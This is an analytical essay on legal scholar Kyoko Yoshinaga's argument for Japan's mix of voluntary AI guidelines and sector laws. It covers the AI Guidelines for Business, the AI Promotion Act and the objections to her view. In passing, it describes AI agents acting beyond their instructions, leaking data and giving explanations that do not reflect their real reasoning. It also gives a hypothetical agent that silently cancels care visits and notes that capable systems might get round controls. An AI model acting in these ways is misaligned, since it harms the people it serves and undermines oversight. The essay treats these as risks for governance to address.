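# Kyoko Yoshinaga on Japan's soft-law approach to AI governance

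## Yoshinaga's career and the Japanese guidelines she helped write

Kyoko Yoshinaga (吉永京子) is a legal scholar at Keio University in Japan who studies AI law and policy. She argues that Japan governs AI well by combining non-binding guidelines for AI in general with binding law for particular sectors, such as finance and road traffic. She makes this argument mainly in *Perspectives on the EU AI Act and Emerging Technology Regulation* (2024), an article in Keio's magazine Mita-hyoron, and *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute.

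In this debate, soft law means guidelines, principles and codes that state what a government or industry expects but are not legally binding. Hard law means legally binding rules, such as statutes, whether or not they carry penalties. Japan's AI Promotion Act, a 2025 statute on AI research, development and use, therefore counts as hard law even though it contains no penalties. Agile governance means governing by repeatedly setting goals, checking results and revising the rules as technology changes.

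### Two decades of work for the ministries

From 2003 to 2023 Yoshinaga was a researcher at Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese think tank. According to Georgetown Law's undated profile, *Kyoko Yoshinaga*, she specialised there in information technology and cybersecurity and helped government ministries make policy and rules. She later took on compliance and risk management in the AI development division. So she has worked both with the people who draft guidelines and in a business that has to act on them.

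The most recent dated source for Yoshinaga's titles, the byline of the November 2025 NBR commentary, lists her as a Project Associate Professor at Keio's Graduate School of Media and Governance and an Affiliate Scholar at Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law and Policy. The 2024 article and the OECD's undated profile, *Kyoko Yoshinaga*, give her older Georgetown title, non-resident fellow. The profile also lists visiting posts at Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the University of Tokyo.

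At Georgetown she founded the AI Governance Series in winter 2020 with the law professors Anupam Chander and Nikolas Guggenberger. Its guests have included the US senator Ron Wyden, OpenAI's strategy chief Jason Kwon and Brando Benifei of the European Parliament. In April 2022 she moderated a panel on the Japanese model, and Georgetown Law's *AI Governance Series* records that she first asked the panel whether soft law would work for AI. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, who had helped write several of the government's guidelines, answered firmly that it would.

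She has also been an expert at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that works on putting the OECD's AI principles into practice, since January 2023. She was a member of the expert committee through which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) prepared the AI Guidelines for Business, the document central to her argument. She advises the AI ethics boards of several companies, including SoftBank. She and Naohiro Furukawa wrote the book *Responsible AI and Rules*, published in May 2024.

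Yoshinaga assesses a system that she helped to build. She mentions her place on the committee in the Mita-hyoron article, but neither the NBR commentary nor its author's note does. Moonshot, a national research programme, supported the work behind both texts. SoftBank is among the companies whose practices are case studies in the appendix to the guidelines, according to the slides *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026) by METI and its partner on the guidelines, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). None of this makes her wrong, and she knows first-hand how the drafting went. But her judgement that the guidelines work is an insider's, and it needs evidence from people who had no part in writing them.

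### From eight principles to one set of guidelines

Yoshinaga begins her account in April 2016, when Japan chaired the G7 and the group's technology ministers met in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's minister of internal affairs and later prime minister, proposed eight principles for AI researchers and developers. They covered safety, security, transparency, accountability, privacy, ethics, help for users, and controllability, under which developers should pay attention to whether humans can keep a system under control. Yoshinaga says the proposal started the international discussion that led to the OECD's AI principles in 2019.

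MIC built on the list in July 2017 with its guidelines for AI research and development. It kept the eight principles and added a ninth, collaboration, under which developers should make AI systems that can connect and work with one another. The English title, "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions", suggests that the ministry intended them for an international audience.

In March 2019 the Cabinet Office published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which widened the focus from AI developers to society as a whole. The document derives seven principles from three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability). Some of the principles, such as privacy and security, had appeared in earlier guidelines. Those on education, fair competition and innovation were new, as was the rule that the use of AI must not infringe the rights that the constitution and international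 standards guarantee. In August 2019 MIC published the AI Utilization Guidelines, which set out ten principles on the risks of using AI. They are based partly on the observation that AI systems keep changing as they learn from data, so a developer's checks before release cannot catch every problem.

All of this left companies with principles but little help in applying them, which METI set out to provide. Yoshinaga writes that MIC looked after principles and public trust, while METI promoted industrial innovation and translated the principles for business. METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, version 1.1, gave companies goals for action and hypothetical examples of how to meet them. An endnote in the NBR commentary mistakenly dates this document to July 2022. Yoshinaga's own 2024 article gives January 2022, as does the official timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*,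 a set of slides by the METI official Iino (飯野, 2024).

A Japanese company that wanted to follow government guidance on AI now had three sets of guidelines from two ministries to read, as well as the Social Principles. In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council called for "guardrails" to deal with risks while still promoting AI, and the two ministries began merging the three guidelines, with the Social Principles as the foundation. According to MIC and METI's overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), they worked with expert committees and a working group of practitioners, and sought the views of about 100 outside experts. A public consultation in early 2024 drew nearly 4,000 comments. The ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024.

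Yoshinaga considers the joint authorship itself an achievement. Drawing on her years of work for government agencies, she writes that "it is very rare for multiple ministries to collaborate on issuing guidelines", and she hopes they will continue to do so. The merger also helps companies, which can consult one text instead of the three older ones.

### How the guidelines work

The current text is MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026). The main part explains the values behind the guidelines and what businesses should do. A longer appendix covers how to do it, with checklists, worksheets and imaginary cases. Seven of the ten common principles apply to each business's own conduct: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries hope that businesses will work with the rest of society on the other three, which are education,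 fair competition and innovation.

What a business should do beyond the common principles depends on its role:

- A developer builds AI systems, which includes collecting data and training models.
- A provider builds those systems into applications, products or services and supplies them to others.
- A business user uses the result in its own operations.

One company can have several roles at once. A company that trains an existing model further and then sells a service that runs on it is both a developer and a provider. The guidelines don't cover people who use AI outside business or those who only supply data.

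The fairness principle illustrates this division. Under the guidelines, every business should try to eliminate unfair and harmful bias on grounds such as race, gender, age or religion. It should also recognise that some bias is unavoidable and decide whether what remains is acceptable. Suppose the product is software that ranks job applicants (METI's walkthrough in the appendix is also about hiring). The developer should train the model on representative data and check the system for unfair bias, meaning bias that disadvantages particular people or groups without a rational explanation.

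The provider, which turns the model into a recruitment service, should look for bias in the outside information and services that the product uses. It should regularly evaluate the model's inputs, outputs and reasons and, if necessary, press the developer to re-examine the model. It should also consider the interface, because a screen that hides most of the applicants could unintentionally restrict a recruiter's decision.

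The employer, as the business user, should enter fair data, watch for bias in its own prompts and take responsibility for deciding whether to act on the ranking. Under a separate item on accountability, it should tell applicants that it is using AI to help evaluate them, have a human make a reasonable judgement, and give an explanation to any applicant who demands one.

The fairness items include no numerical test, and nobody outside the company decides whether its data are representative enough. MIC and METI deliberately set goals and let each business decide how to meet them. They explain in the preface that detailed rules might inhibit innovation and that legislation lags behind the technology.

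By the same thinking, a business should estimate how severe and how likely a possible harm is, then match its precautions to that estimate. Too few precautions could lead to people being harmed and the public turning against AI, while too many could deprive society of its benefits. In *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）のポイント*, a lawyer's guide for companies, Minoda (簑田) recommends assessing each type of use separately, sorting the risks into bands such as high, medium and low, and planning a level of response for each band.

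Agile governance comes in at two levels. Inside the company it is a management cycle:

1. The company analyses the benefits and risks of the AI system, along with its surroundings, including public acceptance.
2. It decides whether to go ahead and, if so, sets goals for governing the system.
3. It designs a management system to meet those goals, and runs it.
4. It monitors whether the management system works, and improves it.
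5. When regulation or other outside conditions change, it analyses the risks again and revises the goals if necessary.

The ministries treat their own text the same way, calling it a "living document" that they plan to keep updating with the help of outside experts. *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, a slide deck by METI official Nagano (永野), puts the pace at roughly one or two updates a year, with no fixed schedule.

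At a joint committee meeting on 14 March 2024, a month before the guidelines were published, Yoshinaga reported that she often heard companies complain that the draft had too many requirements. According to MIC's minutes of the meeting, *合同会議 議事概要* (2024), she replied that the guidelines are soft law and that the cases and checklists in them are only examples. She said each company should start with what it can manage, build its own arrangements and fill any gaps the guidelines leave. She added that hard law might eventually have to deal with some problems. Her answer is helpful for a small firm facing a long checklist, but it also means that a company can leave a good deal undone and still correctly say that it is using the guidelines as intended.

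### The revisions up to version 1.2

Accounts of the revisions differ, mainly because some leave out the minor update of November 2024. The cover of MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.01版）* (2024) is dated 22 November 2024, and that of their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025) is dated 28 March 2025. Yoshinaga's commentary has both months right. For version 1.1 the ministries planned a larger update, with a new inventory of AI risks, advice on contracts, and additional material on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or programs).

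Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026, mainly adding material on AI agents and "physical AI". The ministries define AI agents as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously to achieve a specific goal. Physical AI uses sensors to take in its surroundings and then acts without human intervention. In their slides on the revision, the ministries warn that an agent may do things nobody intended or send internal data to outsiders. They add that its connections to many other systems give attackers more ways in, and that its complexity can make it harder to control.

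Under the new advice, providers should build in points at which a human makes the decision, and give an agent only the permissions it needs. Users should review the record of what an agent has done. Developers get a warning that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are plausible but are not an account of how it reached that decision. This warning is useful to companies that plan to audit their agents by asking them to explain their decisions.

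The guidelines now also make developers explicitly responsible for training a model further after its release, including training meant to keep its behaviour in line with human intentions and values. MIC and METI moved discriminatory output from the list of technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, reasoning that technical properties alone cannot determine whether an output is discriminatory. Because the text had grown long enough to put off small firms and local governments, they also prepared a draft user's guide for organisations new to the subject and a simple chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines.

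A yearly revision is quick by the standards of legislation, which supports Yoshinaga's case for soft law, but the guidelines still trailed the technology on AI agents. MIC and METI's slides for the previous round, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和６年度更新内容* (2025), already list a request to cover agents among the comments received. The ministries added a definition a year later. They have left fuller treatment of "agentic AI", their term for systems that pursue a goal through several agents, to a later revision. For now, the guidelines cover it in a footnote and a remark that it may amplify the risks. Version 1.2 was still the latest in August 2026, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

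## Why Yoshinaga thinks voluntary guidelines work in Japan, and the objections

Yoshinaga makes two claims for the guidelines that need different evidence. She thinks soft law is desirable for Japan, in that binding rules for AI in general would do more harm than good. She also thinks it is effective there, because Japanese companies follow guidance they could legally ignore. Either claim could be true without the other. If companies ignored the guidelines, Japan would have room to innovate but little protection. If they obeyed whatever the government wrote, binding law would work too, so effectiveness alone can't show that guidelines are the better choice.

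Yoshinaga writes in her 2024 article that neither soft law nor hard law is better in itself, and that each country should choose what suits its economy, its legal and corporate culture, and its existing laws.

### Why she prefers soft law

In the NBR commentary, Yoshinaga adopts the reasons the ministries give in the preface to the guidelines. The ministries argue, among other things, that legislation is slow, that detailed rules could harm innovation, and that Japan needs AI to help with labour shortages as its population ages.

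The labour argument has independent support. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed Japan's AI policy in the journal *Risk Sciences* in 2026. According to KeAi Publishing's summary, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, they describe labour shortages in agriculture, nursing, construction, retail and logistics. The engineers who maintain Japan's ageing industrial IT systems are also close to retirement. Yokoyama thinks Japan's urgent problem is what it loses by not using AI, rather than the risk of using it.

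The labour shortage is a reason to spread AI, but only indirectly a reason for soft law. A nursing home might buy an AI product sooner if a binding standard assured it that the product was safe. Wang and Yokoyama's surveys support this possibility. Japanese respondents scored among the highest of the countries compared on objective tests of AI knowledge, but had the least confidence in their own understanding. They were reluctant to use AI mostly because they didn't trust it. If mistrust is what keeps people from using AI, the labour shortage could justify stricter rules as easily as lighter ones.

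Yoshinaga is blunter about innovation in her 2024 article than in the commentary. She writes that Japanese companies, especially listed ones, tend to avoid even slight risks, so if Japan suddenly regulated AI comprehensively, "no one would want to develop AI". She gives no figures for this, and taken literally it is too strong. A member of a Cabinet Office working group on Japan's AI legislation made a milder version of the argument at the group's first meeting in October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, the member warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them. That is an objection to vague rules, whereas Yoshinaga fears detailed ones, which would at least tell companies what applies to them.

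Yoshinaga also argues that existing law can handle many of the risks. Hiroki Habuka broadly agrees in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. He thinks it is reasonable to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures because AI mostly amplifies existing risks instead of creating new kinds. But a member of the working group pointed out that Japan's sector laws don't reach the development and testing of models, because they regulate activity close to the point of use.

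Tagui Ichikawa offers a different explanation for Japan's choice in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), arguing that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about where AI might lead, and that Japan's legal system makes it hard to regulate a technology purely as a precaution. If so, Japan chose soft law partly because few people were demanding anything else. The government's choice would then be weak evidence for Yoshinaga's reasons, though it wouldn't refute them.

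### Why she expects companies to comply

Yoshinaga writes that companies in Japan tend to follow government guidelines without any legal obligation, which she attributes to the long relationship between government and industry. People she meets abroad tell her that Japan is lucky, because in their countries nobody follows a rule that isn't binding. She also notes that binding rules can fail. She reports that a New York City law requiring notice of the use of AI in hiring is not thought to work very well.

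Her explanation has several parts, which a hypothetical company can illustrate. A listed Japanese software firm has built an AI assistant that answers customers' questions for insurers. Under the guidelines, the firm should assess the risks and test for bias before release, which would delay the launch by two months. No statute requires the testing, so the managers would need some other reason to do it.

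Yoshinaga believes voluntary guidelines work in Japan partly because companies there fear reputational harm far more than legal penalties and often treat AI ethics as part of their corporate social responsibility. If the assistant turned out to give older customers worse answers, the insurers might drop it, and reporters would ask whether the firm had followed the guidelines.

She supports this with an analogy to personal data. When the press reports that a Japanese company has leaked personal information, the company's reputation drops immediately, so companies take care to comply with the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. But that Act is binding law, so the example can't show what companies would do if damage to their reputation were the only threat.

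The analogy still has some value. *Japan passes innovation focused AI governance bill*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a commentator who points out that administrative penalties are often a last resort in Japan and gives the data protection Act as an example. So frequent penalties are probably not what makes companies careful with data. But a statute also defines wrongdoing, which gives the press and the public a standard to judge by. The AI guidelines leave much of that definition to each company. The software firm could skip the bias test and explain that it had adapted the guidelines to its circumstances, and it would be hard to contradict.

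Her argument is also in tension with her point about innovation. If companies fear disgrace far more than legal penalties, it isn't obvious why a law with penalties would scare them away from AI when guidelines do not. Breaking a law is probably more disgraceful than not following a guideline, but then guidelines must also put less pressure on companies to behave well.

People also have to notice a failure before they can punish it. Victims often find out about a data leak, but a skipped bias test may leave no trace unless something goes wrong and somebody connects the two. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared rules and guidance in places without a frontier AI developer. Seven of the twenty, not including Japan, had provisions requiring assessors to share a risk assessment with a named authority. Ichikawa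 adds that the Japanese public long took less interest in AI ethics than people elsewhere, although ChatGPT made the risks more of a public issue.

Yoshinaga also writes that a company that ignores ministry guidance may lose government support or face stricter regulation later. A Japanese expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed went further, saying that companies understand such guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was government guidance to screen telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The text named nobody, but everyone understood the target. This supports Yoshinaga's argument, but it is one interviewee's view of a case in which the government cared a great deal about the result. The government may care much less whether a software firm has tested an insurance assistant for bias.

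The threat of losing government support also works differently from the threat of stricter regulation. A ministry can withhold a subsidy from only the firm that neglected the guidelines. Stricter rules would apply to the whole industry, including firms that had complied, so each firm has an incentive to leave compliance to others. The threat of stricter rules should therefore work best where a few large companies dominate, or where a trade association can get its members to comply. That threat is at least real, since a government panel outlined a bill on 27 November that would add penalties to the AI Promotion Act, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

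Yoshinaga thinks that leading organisations become implicitly committed to guidelines they helped to write, and ignoring them would certainly be embarrassing. But a company with a director on the drafting committee can also steer the text towards what it already does, in which case its later compliance is genuine but changes little. Yoshinaga observes that many technology companies were already adhering to the three earlier guidelines, though she cites no source for this. Even if true, it fits both explanations, because it doesn't show whether those companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

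She also credits wide consultation. The committee included academics, lawyers, start-ups and civil-society organisations as well as major technology firms, and she thinks this made the guidelines more legitimate and won them broad support. That is plausible, since a firm is more likely to follow a rule it considers fair and practical, even if it wasn't on the committee. But consultation would do little for a firm that agrees with the guidelines and can't afford to apply them.

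### How government contracts make the principles compulsory

In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on how the government should buy and use generative AI. Yoshinaga writes that it reinforces compliance by applying the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business throughout procurement and contracting. The guideline also created an Advisory Board on Advanced AI, which receives information about risks from ministries and agencies and advises all of them.

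Suppose the software firm wants to sell its assistant to a ministry. Under the 2026 version of the guideline, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, the ministry uses check sheets that set requirements for testing and for conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the stated requirements. The system has to pass verification before its release and again after a major update to the model. If something goes wrong, the firm and the ministry both have to report it. To make the sale, the firm therefore has to do the two months of testing that it could have skipped for its insurers.

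Government procurement differs from the other pressures because someone outside the company checks compliance. Few rules on AI provide for that. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the prohibitions they catalogued in twenty jurisdictions did not indicate who would notice a breach. A procuring ministry in Japan is one of their few examples of a monitor other than the regulated company. But the requirements bind only companies that sell to the government, and incident reports stay within the state, so outsiders cannot use them to hold anyone to account.

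In an October 2025 article, Tsugihiro Okada and Fumiya Igarashi, lawyers at Baker McKenzie, question whether "soft law" is still the right name for rules attached to public money. They give the example of the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries' guidelines on contracts for AI and data, which are meant to protect farmers' know-how. No law requires anyone to follow the guidelines, but when a farmer or cooperative uses a government subsidy to adopt smart farming equipment, the service contract for the system must comply with them. Okada and Igarashi note that some scholars call this "semi-hard law".

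A farmer who takes the subsidy must follow the guidelines to get the money, so it makes little practical difference that they are still soft law for a farmer who pays without one. Yoshinaga could fairly reply that this is part of her case, since she lists lost government support among the reasons to comply. But it changes the lesson for other countries, because if public money secures much of the compliance, Japan's success owes less to a culture of trust and more to spending power, which other governments also have. Compliance by government suppliers is also poor evidence that companies without public contracts would comply.

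### Small firms and foreign developers

If the software firm had only twelve people, no listed shares, no committee seat and no subsidy, and sold only to private clients, newspapers would rarely report its failures and the ministries might not know it exists. Ichikawa agrees with Yoshinaga that most Japanese businesses accept and comply with soft-law norms, but argues that guidelines often don't reach small and medium-sized firms and that malicious actors will ignore them. Ichikawa concludes that soft law reduces only unintentional risks, especially those from large companies.

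Wang and Yokoyama found that smaller firms lack the money, technical staff and managerial authority to replace old systems and redesign their work. They were explaining why smaller firms that try AI don't go on to build it into their operations, but a firm without technical staff will also struggle to test a model for bias. Pressure from customers could partly compensate. A large insurer with a reputation to protect may refuse to buy an untested assistant, whatever the supplier's size.

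The assistant may well run on a model from abroad, since Japan has no frontier AI developer. Yoshinaga says foreign companies that don't comply could also face operational restrictions or tighter oversight, but she does not explain who would impose the restrictions or under what power. A foreign developer that wants Japanese customers and government contracts has some of the same reasons to cooperate as a Japanese one, but it is less likely to depend on a ministry's goodwill or to have helped draft the guidelines. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, discussions in the Diet, Japan's parliament, made clear that the AI Promotion Act should apply to foreign companies. But the Act contains no penalties for anyone.

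Some Japanese developers worry about the imbalance. SB Intuitions told the Cabinet Office working group in November 2026 that if rules did not reach services from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions at home, 日本時事新聞 reported in a later article. SB Intuitions was discussing binding rules, but the same complaint applies when a company pays to follow voluntary guidelines and its foreign competitors don't. Foreign companies disagreed with one another. Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough and supported clear rules for those building the most advanced models, while Google warned against rigid regulation and asked the group to avoid duties that apply before release.

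### Evidence on compliance

Yoshinaga gives reasons why companies might comply, but neither of her texts cites a survey or other measurement of how many do. She relies on her own long experience and on what people tell her.

Figures on AI use don't show whether companies follow the guidelines, because a company can use AI widely and still ignore them. Wang and Yokoyama found that since the AI Promotion Act passed, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply and trial use within companies has come close to international levels. But the gap in deployment between large and smaller firms has not narrowed, and firms still rate themselves near the bottom of the scale for progress in transforming how they work. It would be more useful to survey companies on which systems they had assessed, what they had tested and what they changed as a result, and then check a sample of the answers.

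The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the government's own inquiries. The AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate and give guidance, but it depends on companies to cooperate. According to 日本時事新聞, one view at the working group's first meeting was that this voluntary system works in some places and not in others, and that it may be time to require some disclosures by law. The group's outline of 18 November records that some companies did not cooperate with government inquiries, but doesn't identify the companies or the inquiries.

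Yoshinaga claims only that most companies take guidance seriously, and a company can refuse to help with an inquiry and still follow the guidelines. But a government request puts more direct pressure on a company than a published guideline does, and her account implies that Japanese companies should be especially reluctant to refuse one. If the companies that refused were Japanese, their refusals would count against her explanation. If they were foreign, her account of Japanese companies could still be right, but her assurance about foreign ones would look weak.

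Wang and Yokoyama agree with Yoshinaga that administrative guidance, companies' concern for their reputation and close ties between ministries and business allow voluntary guidelines to constrain companies. But they warn that voluntary compliance is weak protection against rare, high-impact events, even when most companies comply. Guidelines have largely succeeded if 95 out of 100 companies test their chatbots for bias, but if five out of 100 developers of powerful models fail to guard against their use in cyberattacks, attackers can turn to those five. Concern for reputation also helps less here, because a company that has never seen such a disaster may not plan for it.

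Wang and Yokoyama also worry that Japan may have made it harder to turn to regulation later by writing the promotion of AI into law. They saw the yearly revision of the government's AI Basic Plan as a way to change policy without reopening the law, but the government is now reopening it anyway. The working group's outline would put binding safety duties on providers of AI powerful enough to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, and would leave most other risks to existing laws and guidelines.

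## When Yoshinaga thinks binding law is needed

Yoshinaga wants Japan to use binding laws as well as guidelines. In her 2024 article she recommends starting with guidelines for AI in general and then legislating in individual fields as necessary. She writes in the NBR commentary that people have sometimes mistaken the Japanese approach for "hands-off" regulation. She presents it as a hybrid because the Diet also amends the binding laws for particular fields as the technology changes.

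### The sector laws

The Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms requires platform providers to ensure fairness in the digital market. It doesn't target AI, but platforms use AI to choose much of what they display and recommend, so Yoshinaga thinks the law makes algorithms more transparent and fair. A shop whose goods drop in a marketplace's rankings has the same complaint whether a neural network or a simple formula caused the drop.

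The Financial Instruments and Exchange Act requires firms that use algorithms to trade at high speed to register and manage their risks. Because of registration, the authorities know who these traders are before anything goes wrong. The AI guidelines have no provision for registration.

The Road Traffic Act now allows Level 4 driving, a new use of AI, under certain conditions that serve as the safeguard. Level 4 is the second-highest level on a scale from SAE, an engineering association. At this level, the vehicle drives itself within set limits, such as a fixed route, and doesn't need a person ready to take over.

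Yoshinaga also lists amendments to the Copyright Act and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which were meant to make it easier to develop and train AI models. These amendments are as binding as the rules for traders, but they loosen constraints on developers, so counting them as protections would overstate how much protection Japan has.

A newer data protection bill, which the Cabinet approved on 7 April 2026, would loosen some rules and tighten others. The law firm Miyake (2026) explains in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* that the bill doesn't mention generative AI but would affect how companies collect training data and adapt models. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the July 2026 draft of the government's second AI Basic Plan, companies could share personal data without consent if the recipient used it only for AI development that counts as compiling statistics. Companies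 that broke the conditions could face a financial surcharge. The bill had not yet passed when the government wrote the draft.

Outside these fields, general law still applies, so the victim of a faulty AI product can sue even if no sector law mentions AI. In April 2026 METI published a guide to civil liability for harm involving AI. According to One Asia Lawyers, the guide distinguishes AI that assists a human from AI that a human relies on or that replaces a human.

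The examples show that Japan will legislate when it can identify a particular activity and a particular harm. They are weaker evidence that it can regulate general-purpose AI models, because one such model can do many tasks, such as writing advertisements and searching for software flaws, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for all of them.

### Her conditions for stricter regulation

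In her 2024 article, Yoshinaga writes that regulation beyond sector laws and guidelines will be necessary for military AI and the government's own use of AI, and also if AI advances to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she describes as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks. She adds that regulation will be "unavoidable" if companies stop following the AI Guidelines for Business and harm people and society by developing and using AI as they please.

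Armies and ministries were already using AI when Yoshinaga wrote, so Japan could regulate that use without waiting. AGI is harder to use as a trigger for binding law because experts don't agree on how to recognise it.

The condition about companies is met only when they have abandoned the guidelines and caused actual harm. That could work for a chatbot that gives older customers worse answers, since the government can step in after the first complaints. But if a model could help someone attack a power grid, the government would have to wait for the attack that the law ought to prevent. Yoshinaga also doesn't explain how officials would find out that companies had stopped following the guidelines.

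She ends the 2025 commentary with a broader warning that the government may need to take further steps, including stronger regulation, if existing soft law cannot ensure responsible development and use. She no longer requires harm to have happened, so the government could act on a risk. But "may need" is more cautious than "unavoidable", and she does not say who would decide that soft law had failed.

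### The AI Promotion Act

The AI Promotion Act grew out of an interim report that the government's AI Strategy Council and a study group on AI legislation published on 4 February 2025. The report recommended a statute to support the government's guidelines and fact-finding. The Cabinet approved a bill on 28 February and the Diet passed it on 28 May. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters followed on 1 September. Yoshinaga gives only the September date, but companies' duty to cooperate began on 4 June.

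The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives the official reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were anxious about the technology.

Most of the Act's 28 articles are about the government. The main exception is Article 7, which covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in business. It applies to a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot as well as to the chatbot's developer. In the English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with measures taken by national and local government. Cooperation is the firmest duty the Act places on companies, and there is no separate duty to make AI safe.

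Under Article 16 the government collects information about AI, analyses cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and considers countermeasures. It then gives companies guidance, advice or information, or takes "other necessary measures". Article 13 requires it to draw up guidelines in line with international norms. The AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, drafts the AI Basic Plan and coordinates policy. The Act contains no penalties, but a supplementary provision requires the government to review how the law is working and act on the results if necessary.

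Yoshinaga expects the Act to operate alongside the AI Guidelines for Business, which are soft law, and thinks that together they establish norms that companies are encouraged to follow. Her reading fits the Act's text well, though she writes only that the Act "currently" has no penalties. One Asia Lawyers focus more on what might come later and call the Act a bridgehead for stricter regulation.

Committees in both houses of the Diet had prepared for that possibility by attaching resolutions that asked the government to consider regulation, graded by risk, if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not easily handle. Japan could then regulate even if every company had followed the guidelines, a case in which Yoshinaga's 2024 condition about companies would not justify regulation.

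### If a company refused to cooperate

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that schedules home visits for care agencies. After an update, the agent cancels several hundred visits without telling anyone, and two elderly clients end up in hospital. The Cabinet Office asks the company for the agent's logs and pre-release test results, but the company refuses.

The government could still investigate by asking the care agencies, the families and outside engineers. It could send the company guidance on preventing a repeat and warn other companies that use similar agents. One Asia Lawyers points out that Article 16 is worded as something the government is to do rather than may do, so officials have little excuse for staying silent. The AI Strategy Headquarters could also ask the company directly for help, but Article 25 lets it only "ask" private companies, and only when it finds this particularly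 necessary.

The company would probably be in breach of Article 7, but the Act attaches no consequence to a breach. Officials could not use the Act to fine the company, search its offices, make it hand over the logs or order it to switch off the agent. Yoshinaga writes that the Act authorises ministries to request information from businesses, which is fair if "request" is not taken to mean "demand". "Other necessary measures" sounds wider, but the phrase mentions neither fines nor binding orders, and it would be a stretch to read either into it. The company could also point to the committees' resolutions, which ask the government to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive demands for disclosure.

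Other laws might help, since the families could sue and the police could investigate if they suspected a crime. But those processes are meant to decide who is to blame, which may take years, and the government needs to know within days whether the same fault could cancel visits elsewhere.

The government's remaining means of pressure is publicity. According to One Asia Lawyers, press reports suggest it may name companies in some cases. The Act improves on the guidelines here, because refusing an official request is much harder to explain away than skipping a test that the guidelines recommend. Being named would hurt a listed company that sells to cautious care agencies. Naming would be less effective if the logs showed that managers had known about the fault, because the company might accept criticism for secrecy to avoid worse criticism for negligence.

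### Her case for controllability

In the NBR commentary, Yoshinaga suggests that as AI systems become more autonomous, Japan might revive the principle from its 2017 research and development guidelines that "developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems." She develops the idea in "Controllability as a Core Principle for AGI Governance and Safety", a chapter for a Springer conference volume. The chapter is dated 2025 in the commentary and 2026 in her Keio University staff profile, *吉永 京子*, which includes its abstract.

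Yoshinaga argues that transparency, explainability and accountability are no longer enough once AI systems are too complex for humans to fully understand or control, and that controllability should then become the main concern. She thinks this matters most in critical sectors such as healthcare, finance and infrastructure, and when the AI is part of a physical object such as a robot.

Yoshinaga's technical proposals include building control into AI systems from the start, fail-safes, backup mechanisms, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), adversarial testing, and sandboxing (confining a system to an isolated environment). For organisations, she recommends continuous monitoring, ethics boards, several layers of audit, and plans for keeping the business running if the AI fails. She also wants regulation. She describes the work as preliminary.

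Control can be the central principle even for systems that humans cannot fully control, because people can limit what a system does without understanding why it does it. The care company may never learn why its agent cancelled the visits, but it could have required a human to approve any cancellation of more than ten at once. Such a limit is harder to enforce when the system is capable enough to find a way around it, and developers would then need evidence that their controls work.

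The old wording is too weak for this, because a developer could pay attention to controllability, conclude that its system was hard to control, and release it anyway. If Japan revived the principle, it would do better to ask developers to show which controls they had tested and what happened when the tests failed.

Yoshinaga's definition of AGI also affects her conditions for regulation. In the chapter, she uses the term for systems with significantly more autonomy than current ones, which is a lower bar than human-level ability at everything. In the draft of the second AI Basic Plan, the government describes agents that make their own plans, carry them out, check the results and correct them. Such agents may already meet her definition, depending on how much autonomy counts as "significantly" more.

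### Policy since December 2025

The government's first steps under the Act stayed close to the model Yoshinaga had described. On 19 December 2025 the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the appropriateness guidelines provided for in Article 13. They aren't binding and set no absolute standard. Under the guidelines, businesses and research institutions should involve senior managers in overseeing AI, explain within reason where training data came from, work on ways to identify AI-generated content, plan for breakdowns, and keep talking to the people whose data they use. One Asia Lawyers places the guidelines between the Act, which sets the framework, and the more practical AI Guidelines for Business.

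The appropriateness guidelines list ten elements for everyone to consider, including safety, security and transparency. Controllability isn't on the list, though Yoshinaga also proposes planning for breakdowns.

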